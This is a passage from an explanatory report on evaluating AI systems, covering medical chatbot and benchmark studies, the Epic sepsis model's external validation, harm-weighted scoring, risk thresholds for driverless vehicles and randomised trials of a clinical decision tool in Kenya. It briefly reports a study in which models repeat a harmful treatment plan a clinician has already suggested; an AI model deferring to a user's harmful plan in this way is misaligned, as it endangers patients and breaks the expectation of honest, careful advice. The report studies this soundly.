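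The participants were imagining that they were ill. Somebody with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or panic. Another limitation is that the researchers collected the data in autumn 2024, and the models are now very old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with members of the public and newer models, so the evidence on whether the gap has closed is indirect.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers written by other physicians. Failing to ask for missing context, one of the faults that Bean and colleagues had found, was also less common in the model's answers than in the physicians'. OpenAI's automated monitors of real health conversations flagged factual problems 71% less often than two months earlier. These are the company's own figures, and they measure the answers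 rather than what people did after reading them.

Better answers may not be enough if readers can't tell which ones are good. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between the answers of three chatbots, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Fifteen raters is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the larger study, in which people failed to pick out the correct suggestions.

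Newer tests also check whether a model can draw out the information it needs. For *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 333 cases in which a model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and records a diagnosis. The model passes a case only if it gets the diagnosis right, asks about every topic the clinician marked as essential, carries out every required action and stays within set limits. Claude Opus 5 got 90.7% of the diagnoses right but passed only 29.4% of the cases, the best result among 31 models. The scoring is harsh, since missing one essential question fails the case, and a busy doctor would presumably fail many cases too. Still, the gap between the two scores shows how much a diagnosis score leaves out. Clinicians rated the simulated conversations as more realistic than a set of reference dialogues based on real ones. But simulated patients aren't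 a substitute for real users, because they can sound convincing and still be far better than real patients at using the model's advice.

#### Doctors as users

In an early randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though doctors know better than the public which symptoms matter. Doctors with access scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

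The revised version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment with a better result, though doctors still missed much of the potential benefit of AI help. Each of 101 American generalist doctors, recruited in 2026, worked on six real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. They wrote better treatment plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. They tended to use the model briefly, averaging 1.8 exchanges per case, and often left out its good suggestions. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's responses to them.

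Using more of the advice is also risky. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 decisions without knowing that the model's answers or citations were wrong on some of the questions. The model raised their accuracy but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. Clinicians can also influence the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined how models repeat a harmful plan that a clinician has already suggested. Neither effect can appear in a test of the model alone. All of these experiments used written questions or cases, unlike the Kenyan trial in "Clinical trials of AI in health care".

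### From one hospital to another

A model can also do well where its developer tested it and badly somewhere else. A well-known case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, whose electronic records system many American hospitals use, built the model to calculate each patient's risk from those records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

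Epic had reported the accuracy of its sepsis model as an area under the curve, or AUC, with values between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then externally validated the model, testing it on data from their own hospital, which had played no part in building it. Across 38,455 stays in 2018 and 2019, the AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. But it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Doctors who get seven false alarms for every real one may well start to ignore the alerts.

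Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. A different alert threshold would have changed the number of false alarms, but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

The change of hospital was probably not the whole explanation. Epic defined the onset of sepsis partly by when clinicians began treating it, whereas the Michigan team used standard clinical criteria. The model also used doctors' orders, including orders for antibiotics, as inputs. Such a model can score well by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, when a warning is of little use.

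In 2022 Epic overhauled the model, adopting a more standard definition of sepsis, reducing the role of antibiotic orders and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model. A single AUC from the developer doesn't exactly describe how any of these models performs, so each hospital needs to validate its own version.

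Language models can also do worse when irrelevant details of a case change. Wu and colleagues had specialists choose changes to each case that should not have affected the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model they tested did worse on the altered cases. Real records are full of such details, which vary from clinic to clinic. The original cases all came from Stanford's academic medical centre, so the scores might not hold for a rural clinic with different patients and fewer specialists nearby.

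### From the average score to the worst error

Doctors rated 99.6% of the responses from OpenAI's tool for clinicians as safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. If real use resembles the test, 4,000 of every million responses would be unsafe or inaccurate. The percentage would be the same whether those responses contained outdated references or fatal doses.

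Errors also tend to cluster in particular kinds of case. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health service soon after its launch in January 2026. They asked it how urgently patients needed care in 60 written cases, each with 16 versions. Half of the cases had a single correct answer, and on these the service was right about 66% of the time overall. It was right in 93% of the cases where the patient should see a doctor within weeks, but in only 48% of the emergencies. In the other 52%, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

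The 52% isn't a good estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in general, because it comes from 64 answers about just two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also made the service answer with one of four letters, so it couldn't add advice about when to go to hospital. In an extra test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke, it missed none in 128 answers. The researchers suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing.

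Overall accuracy can hide how a system performs in emergencies. When the researchers added test results and vital signs to the descriptions, overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, but the share of emergencies that the service missed also rose, from 46.9% to 56.2%. The increase in missed emergencies could be chance, but there was no sign that emergency detection improved as much as overall accuracy did.

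#### Weighting errors by harm

Several recent tests try to solve this by giving dangerous errors more weight. NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, consists of 100 cases and ten variants of each. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across the cases from 1 to 9. A 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 means that omitting it could. Ratings of 2 or 8 indicate a risk of moderate harm, and ratings of 3 or 7 a risk of mild harm. A possible harm counts as severe only if all three raters judged it severe.

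The score combines two quantities. Precision falls when a system recommends harmful actions, and recall falls when it omits necessary ones. Both use weights of 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe:

weighted recall = weights of the necessary actions the system recommends ÷ weights of all the necessary actions

weighted F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a patient needs four actions. Omitting the first could cause severe harm (weight 24), omitting the second could cause moderate harm (weight 8), and omitting either of the other two would have mild consequences (weight 1 each). The weights total 34. A system that recommends everything except the most important action scores 75% on a simple count, but its weighted recall is only 10/34, or 29%. A system that recommends only the most important action scores 25% on the simple count and 71% on weighted recall.

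Wu and colleagues tested 20 leading language models and four AI tools built for clinicians. Depending on the system, following the advice as given could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a tester who looks only for dangerous advice would miss most of them. A doctor might miss them too, because an incomplete answer can look complete. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before they answer, did best. The researchers also scored a policy of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. That comparison is useful for patients who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but weak for those who can see one right away.

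The rates describe potential harm on a chosen set of cases, so they don't predict injuries in real clinics. The automated grader was strict about omissions and often penalized answers for implying advice without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues chose severity weights of 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of the systems stayed stable around those values. That is a sensible statistical reason, but it doesn't establish that patients would consider one severe harm as bad as 24 mild ones.

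Other tests score the riskiest skills separately. *K-Bench* (2026) covers conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health risks. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, but Claude Fable 5 had the best score for judging and exploring risk, so a clinic that chose by overall score could end up with the wrong model. The top overall scores were only 0.01 points apart. Risk scores spanned 43.72 points, but that range covers the whole leaderboard, so the two figures are not directly comparable. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* likewise reports that GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, but that all three models tested made major safety errors, especially in acute and high-risk cases.

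Harm ratings take a lot of doctors' time, and NOHARM needed 12,747 ratings. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a jury of language models to do the scoring. NOHARM already uses AI to match each system's advice to the doctors' list of actions, and this AI grader agreed with doctors about as closely as they agreed with one another. But the jury would also judge which actions are harmful, which doctors did in NOHARM. If it made the same mistakes as the system under test, nobody would notice them.

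Weighting also can't reveal errors that never occur in the test. Ten variants of the same case mostly produce similar results, so NOHARM's 1,100 tasks give roughly as much information as 115 to 185 unrelated cases. A system could complete all 1,100 tasks without a severe error and still make a severe error in one of every hundred real cases.

### Cost and fairness

Harm-weighted scores address only one of the things that capability tests tend to omit. Rystrøm and colleagues want tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to report cost and fairness when the agents are meant for public bodies. They searched more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks and found that 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness and 77.6% reported neither. Only one benchmark reported both.

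A language model did the labelling, and the researchers checked its labels against their own judgements on 54 papers. It agreed with them perfectly about cost and reasonably well about fairness. The researchers agreed less well with one another about fairness, so the 1.9% depends on what one counts as a fairness measure. Even if the true figure were several times higher, a hospital or a benefits office could not learn from most of these benchmarks whether an agent works equally well for everybody it serves.

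Cost and fairness would both be fairly easy to add to a benchmark. A developer who runs one already knows how much they spent on computing. Measuring fairness takes more work, because somebody has to write tasks that differ by language, age or ethnicity and then compare the results. Some researchers have done this, for example by testing agents in 11 languages.

### What capability tests are good for

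Capability tests are still useful because they are much faster than studies with human participants. A regulator who accepted only human studies would nearly always be reading about an obsolete system. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and published it in 2026, and developers had released several newer generations of models by then. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI released two versions of its free chatbot model within about two months.

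A benchmark can give results for a new model within days. Fang and colleagues tested 31 models on the same 333 cases, and Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models and keep a public leaderboard. Every system gets identical tasks, and other researchers can repeat the test. In studies with human participants, variation among the people makes differences between systems harder to detect, so a study needs hundreds of participants to detect even a fairly large effect.

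Capability tests are also good at ruling systems out. DeepSeek-v4-flash diagnosed only 18% of the KlinikeBench cases correctly, so an evaluator can conclude without a clinical trial that it shouldn't interview patients in that setup. A bad result is more informative than a good one, because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge can't pass it on to a user, while one that has it may still fail to. However, a model can also do badly because of the software around it or the way the tester phrased the task. DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 46 percentage points higher when it got all the patient's details at once, so its main problem was with the conversation.

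A good result becomes weaker evidence as a test gets older. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a simple model to explain why. A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems, because some of them will get it right and others won't. As systems improve, more questions become too easy to separate them, and new ones have to come from scarce and expensive experts. Questions also leak into developers' training data, so Wu and colleagues keep 70% of their cases private. When they deliberately trained a model on the public cases, its score became nearly perfect on those but not on the private ones, so a large gap between the two scores is a sign that a system has memorised the answers.

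A hospital choosing between ten tools can reasonably start with a harm-weighted benchmark, drop the tools that do badly, and pay for a proper study of the two or three that remain. This approach assumes that a system behaves in use as it does under test. "Who checks the evidence before approval" examines that assumption. The approach also works only if the hospital does the study. A hospital that simply buys the tool with the highest score won't know how its own doctors and patients will use it.

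## Deciding how safe and how beneficial is enough

Once a system's effects have been measured, for example in deaths per million hours, somebody has to decide whether the result is good enough. A ban on all harm would rule out every useful vehicle and most useful medicines. The Law Commissions' *Automated Vehicles* (2022) quotes a response from the driving-technology company Mobileye, which said that the safest automated vehicle "is the one that never leaves the garage". The Law Commissions are independent bodies that advise on law reform in England, Wales and Scotland, and the British Act of 2024 builds on their review.

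### Five rules for setting the level

An absolute limit is a rate of harm that a system may not exceed, whatever it replaces. The European Commission's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 5,000 hours a year would run for five million hours a year, so it would meet the limit if it caused no more than one death every two years on average. The figure is indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure. The Commission based it on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU, so it is still a comparison with existing vehicles at one point in time, and it will become too lenient if ordinary traffic becomes safer.

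British safety law often requires companies to keep reducing a risk that is already below the limit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, developed this approach for nuclear power stations. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that hold dangerous chemicals, describes an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region and a tolerable region between them. In the tolerable region, a company may run a risk only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The consultancy Risktec gives the usual boundaries, as one person's chance of death in a year:

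| | Workers | Members of the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

HSE chose 1 in 1,000 for workers because it was roughly the risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. Risktec considers that figure lenient for oil, gas and petrochemical sites.

Suppose these rules applied to a driverless fleet that gave each of a city's 200,000 residents a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a crash each year. That risk is in the tolerable region and means two deaths a year on average. A better sensor would prevent one of these deaths but cost £3 million a year. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the sensor would fail a simple comparison of costs and benefits. But the company would probably still have to fit it, because British law lets a company omit a precaution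 only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year, roughly 1 in 40,000 of the population. Driverless cars could therefore be as dangerous as today's traffic and still fall well below the limit of 1 in 10,000. For cars, the duty to keep reducing the risk would matter much more than the limit.

A third rule is that a new system must be no worse than current practice. The European Commission uses this rule in its definition of unreasonable risk, which compares a driverless vehicle with a manually driven one in comparable services. If human-driven taxis cause 20 serious injuries per 100 million miles, driverless taxis would be allowed to cause up to 20. The result depends on what counts as current practice. British insurers told the Law Commissions that the comparison should be with cars that have the most advanced driver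 assistance. If taxis with that equipment cause only 15 serious injuries over the same distance, driverless taxis that cause 17 would pass when compared with the average human-driven taxi but fail when compared with the taxis that have the equipment.

Regulators can also require an overall improvement in safety, which the industry calls a "positive risk balance". Respondents to the Law Commissions suggested improvements of between 5% and 75%. In the taxi example, the two ends of that range would allow 19 and 5 injuries respectively. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed starting at about 5% and asking for another 5% every other year.

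In medicine, a product may cause new harm if its benefits justify the risks. The stroke tool in "Turning a public objective into a measure" gained 30 quality-adjusted life years and lost 9.6 through a fatal bleed, so it could pass this test, although it would fail a rule against any additional deaths from treatment. Road regulators rarely reason this way. During their review, the Law Commissions heard nobody argue that the social or economic benefits of driverless vehicles would justify more road injuries. One likely reason is that patients usually stand to gain from the treatment that puts them at risk, whereas a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi does not benefit from its trip.

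### Which human driver

The United Nations rules of 2026 require a driverless vehicle's driving system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful person, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News reports that supporters include China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. But the rules don't bind everyone yet. The United Nations (2026) will treat Regulation 185, one of the two legal texts, as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of 30 July 2026. Canada also has to write the rules into its own law, as the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

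A careful and competent driver is much harder to beat on safety than an average one. The average includes everyone on the road, even those the Law Commissions describe as "the distracted, drowsy, drunk, drugged or disqualified". Suppose these drivers cover a tenth of all miles but cause half of the serious crashes. If there are 100 serious crashes per 100 million miles overall, the other drivers cause 50 in 90 million miles, or about 56 per 100 million. A driverless car with 80 serious crashes per 100 million miles would be 20% safer than the average driver but over 40% more dangerous than the careful ones.

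The British Act reverses the adjectives to "careful and competent", a phrase from the law on human driving. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes it as the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. Under the UK government's draft safety principles, any data on human drivers should come from comparable places and represent only British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and following the traffic rules.

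No standard had majority support when the Law Commissions consulted on the question. Of 89 responses, 24 preferred "safer than the average human driver", 22 preferred the competent and careful driver, and 5 preferred a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault. The other 38 suggested variations or something else.

#### Testing against a careful driver

The British draft describes careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government decided against a numerical target like a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, the right benchmark varies by type of road, and crash figures will be available only after the minister has had to decide on authorisation. The Dutch vehicle authority is also considering a behavioural approach, in which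 a careful driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The UK government expects that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will, collectively, be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible for people but less certain for software. An examiner who watches a person drive well for 40 minutes can assume that they would recognise a pedestrian in a fancy-dress costume, but a driverless car that did equally well on the same route might not recognise one.

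The alternative is to build a computer model of a careful driver and compare the vehicle with it in simulation. An older UN regulation, on cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, includes two such models. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, using 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in sharply. They replaced the human driver's braking in each recording with each model's.

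One model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. It reacts 1.15 seconds after noticing that a car is leaving its lane, and then brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The other model braked much earlier than the human drivers, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. A manufacturer's system could therefore match the late-braking model and still perform worse than the drivers in the recordings. The test makes those drivers look somewhat better than drivers in general, because a near-crash is by definition one in which the driver avoided a crash, and the researchers left out distracted drivers. Still, a model of a careful driver should avoid crashes that ordinary attentive people avoided.

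The new UN rules leave this choice open. Under proposed guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain whether it applies the careful-driver concept through a reference driver, a set of behaviours or both. Two companies could therefore use quite different tests to meet the same standard.

### The case for deploying early

Waiting for a safer system also has a cost, because people continue to die in crashes in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) makes the best-known argument for accepting a small improvement. RAND is an American research organisation, and its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves did the underlying work. The argument has four premises:

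1. Human drivers kill a great many people, more than 37,000 in the United States in 2016.
2. A car that is slightly safer than the average driver reduces deaths whenever it replaces that driver.
3. Driverless cars become safer as they cover more miles in varied conditions.
4. They will cover those miles much faster if the public can buy them.

If all four are true, early sales save lives straight away and make the cars very safe sooner. In one of RAND's scenarios, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles driven in the US after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and have saved 580,000 lives by 2070.

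The researchers ran 500 scenarios. Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that waiting for a 75% improvement saved fewer lives in the long term than starting at 10%.

Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model calculates deaths from the user's assumptions about how quickly the cars spread and improve, so these figures aren't forecasts. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company and said this had no influence on the research.

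If cars that were 10% safer had driven 5% of American miles in 2016, they would have prevented about 185 of that year's 37,000 road deaths. Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would have prevented over 26,000. Nearly all of the benefit comes from later improvement, so the case for selling a slightly safer car depends on whether mass sales are needed to improve it.

Experience since 2017 suggests that RAND's two scenarios leave out a middle course, in which a company starts small and expands as the evidence improves. Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer crashes of the kind police would normally attend than human drivers did, according to an insurance institute's study described in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*. Waymo achieved this with a fleet in a limited number of cities and without selling cars to the public. This is still a form of early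 deployment, and Waymo needed public roads to do it.

### Objections to a small improvement

#### New kinds of failure

Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes Harvey Rosenfield, founder of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, who warned that driverless cars would "pose new and unprecedented risks" as they mixed with ordinary traffic. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors's driverless taxi service, dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had hit her. A faulty software update can also endanger more roads than a drunk driver does, because it can reach every car in a fleet overnight.

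Supporters of early deployment can reply that crash totals already include the victims of strange failures, and that a company can fix a fault across a whole fleet as quickly as it can introduce one. This argument works for failures common enough to appear in the totals, but a fault that occurs once in ten years and affects thousands of cars at once probably won't appear in the early data. Releasing updates to a few cars first would limit the damage, whatever the crash rate.

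#### Lost trust

Kalra accepts that a backlash after a crash by even a relatively safe vehicle could "grind the industry to a halt", and concludes that the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The Cruise crash is some evidence of how bad a backlash can be. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and General Motors later closed the service, but Waymo kept expanding. The woman survived, however, and a series of deaths might have damaged the whole industry more.

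The Law Commissions describe a moral side to this objection. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. If regulators only required driverless cars to match the average driver, they would be accepting occasional crashes as bad as those caused by drunk drivers, with no driver to punish. An advocate of early deployment could answer that more people will die if regulators block a safer car because nobody can be imprisoned when it crashes. That seems right, but it's also a good argument for penalising the companies, which the Law Commissions recommended when vehicles break road rules.

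#### A wrong estimate

A smaller required improvement is easier to confuse with chance. Suppose a fleet has 90 serious crashes over a distance in which average drivers would have had 100. Because crash counts vary by chance, the fleet's true rate could be anywhere from about 72 to 111 crashes over that distance, so it may be no safer than the drivers. The Law Commissions note that showing a significant difference may take billions of miles of test driving.

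A regulator can also err by waiting for certainty, which may keep a much safer car off the road. A sensible response is to let the fleet grow as the evidence gets stronger, so that a mistaken approval affects few people. But this slows deployment somewhat, and RAND's estimate of lives saved depends on deploying quickly.

### When total deaths fall but pedestrian deaths rise

Total deaths can also fall because danger has moved from one group to another. Motorcyclists and other road users raised this concern with the Law Commissions, and the RAND totals don't separate passenger deaths from pedestrian deaths.

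In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, vehicles run for a billion hours a year. Human drivers cause 100 deaths, 60 among people in vehicles and 40 among pedestrians. Driverless vehicles would cause 80 deaths, 30 among people in vehicles and 50 among pedestrians. Careful and competent human drivers would have caused 70 deaths in total.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute limit of one death per 10 million hours | 0.8 deaths per 10 million hours | Passes |
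| As low as reasonably practicable | A pedestrian's yearly risk is 1 in 200,000, in the tolerable region | Passes only if no reasonable precaution remains |
| No worse than current practice overall | 80 deaths against 100 | Passes |
| At least 10% better than current practice | 20% fewer deaths | Passes |
| At least as safe as careful drivers | 80 deaths against 70 | Fails |
| No group worse off | 50 pedestrian deaths against 40 | Fails |
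| Benefits justify the risks | 30 fewer deaths in vehicles, 10 more among pedestrians | Depends on whether one group's gain can justify another's loss |

The vehicles lower the average person's yearly risk of death from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 125,000, and a defender could point out that nearly everybody is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian. But someone who walks almost everywhere bears more risk and gets almost none of the benefit. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* recognises that society may want to control risks it considers unfair, as well as balance safety against lost benefits.

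The same vehicles could even increase total harm in a place with a different mix of road users. In London in 2019, 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or suffered serious injuries, compared with 575 people in cars. If harm to people in cars halved and harm to everyone else rose by a quarter, as in the example, London would have about 500 more deaths and serious injuries a year.

The Law Commissions expected the British standard to protect existing groups of road users from any increase in risk. The government's draft is weaker, because it requires only that vehicles avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, and it doesn't define the word. Someone will have to decide whether 10 more pedestrian deaths are disproportionate if 30 fewer passengers die. Regulators may be able to avoid this choice, for example by authorising the vehicles only on motorways, where there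 are few pedestrians, until the company has fixed the added risk to pedestrians.

### Who sets the level

Engineers can estimate a risk, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how much of it other people should bear. The Law Commissions concluded that elected ministers should set the safety standard for driverless vehicles and that specialist regulators should apply it to each vehicle. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, called the choice "quintessentially a policy decision". Under the British Act, the transport secretary prepares the statement of safety principles. The consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the statement to Parliament for approval in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

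Britain's nuclear inquiries set an early precedent for asking the public. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk for the public, experts and Parliament to debate, and the tolerability limits came out of that process. HSE later consulted on extending the approach to other industries and received over 150 responses, mostly favourable, according to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* also tells officials to find out what worries people and why, as well as to compare costs and benefits.

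Written consultations mostly attract organisations with a stake in the answer, so the Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops with members of the public in three places. Participants moderately supported the careful-driver standard. They accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than an average driver's, though many found its wording ambiguous. One suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark, and others liked the idea. A survey by the research group DG Cities found that a standard above the careful driver could significantly increase public support for the vehicles.

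The government kept the careful driver as its standard anyway, partly to match the UN rules. A UN working party had adopted the draft of those rules in January 2026, five months before the British consultation opened. The public could still comment on the standard, but the government had a strong reason not to change it.

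## Clinical trials of AI in health care

A hospital that installs a stroke-warning tool in January and counts fewer deaths by July can't tell how much of the improvement came from the tool. It may also have hired a specialist in March, and winter infections would have faded by summer. If it bought the tool after an unusually bad year, its figures would probably have improved anyway, because ordinary years tend to follow bad ones. Medicine's standard solution is the randomised trial, which assigns patients at random to the new treatment or the usual care. Any other differences between the two groups at the start, including in things nobody measured, are then due to luck, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference in results luck alone is likely to produce.

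### Randomising patients, doctors and hospitals

Comparing two groups at the same time can still be biased if somebody chooses who goes into which. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women in Germany's breast screening programme. Radiologists decided, one mammogram at a time, whether to read it with AI support, and the two groups differed as a result. The AI rated mammograms in both groups, and it classed 59.4% as normal in the group read with AI support, compared with 53.3% in the other group.

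In the raw figures, radiologists recalled 44.5 of every 1,000 women for further tests with AI and 38.4 without it. After the researchers adjusted for who read each mammogram and how the AI rated it, the difference reversed, to 37.4 with AI and 38.3 without. The adjusted figures are probably closer to the truth, and a check for remaining bias found very little. But readers have to trust that the researchers adjusted for the right things, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

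Randomising individual patients works badly when one doctor treats both groups, because the doctor may apply to one patient what the AI pointed out in another. Researchers can instead randomise clusters, such as doctors, clinics or whole hospitals. The drawback is that patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The design effect is the factor by which a clustered trial has to be larger:

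design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per cluster. ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike patients in the same cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than any other patients) to 1 (identical). With 90 patients per doctor, an ICC of 0.0056 gives a design effect of 1.5, so a trial of 9,000 patients provides only as much information as one that randomises 6,000 patients individually.

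Stroke researchers have used stepped-wedge trials, in which every hospital eventually gets the tool, but in a random order. In one that Sánchez reviews, four specialist stroke centres introduced software that detects blocked arteries on brain scans and alerts the team. Doctors removed clots from 243 patients, and started the procedure about 11 minutes sooner when they had the software. The trial was too small to show whether patients treated with the software were less disabled afterwards.

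When a new method has another advantage, such as saving staff time, researchers may only need to know that patients do no worse with it. They can test this in a non-inferiority trial, where they decide in advance on a margin, the largest worsening they would accept. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the methods, which is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The new method passes only if the whole range lies on the acceptable side of the margin. A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough, because the trial may have been too small to detect a real difference.

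### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and often has no specialist to ask. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record while the clinician fills it in. A green mark means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell means it has advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but doesn't have to follow it. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

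Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer who thought a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heartbeat prompted her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) evaluated the tool over 39,849 visits. Penda gave it to half of its clinicians, and independent physicians looked for errors in the visit records. Clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer diagnostic error every 18 visits. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

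AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and physicians who judge care from the records may mistake better notes for better care. AI graders can rate the tool even more favorably than physicians do. When GPT-4.1 rated visits from the study, it found 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while physicians found 13% fewer. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose model they were testing.

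#### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. They randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Interviewers who didn't know which group patients were in phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which reports counted as treatment failures.

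In a sample of 2,000 visits, the notes were again better when clinicians had the tool. The odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and of recording an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may come from copied text. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

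The main analysis, which accounted for the clinic and the clinician, gave a result in the opposite direction. The odds ratio was 0.77, which for an event this rare means about 23% fewer failures with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data fit anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

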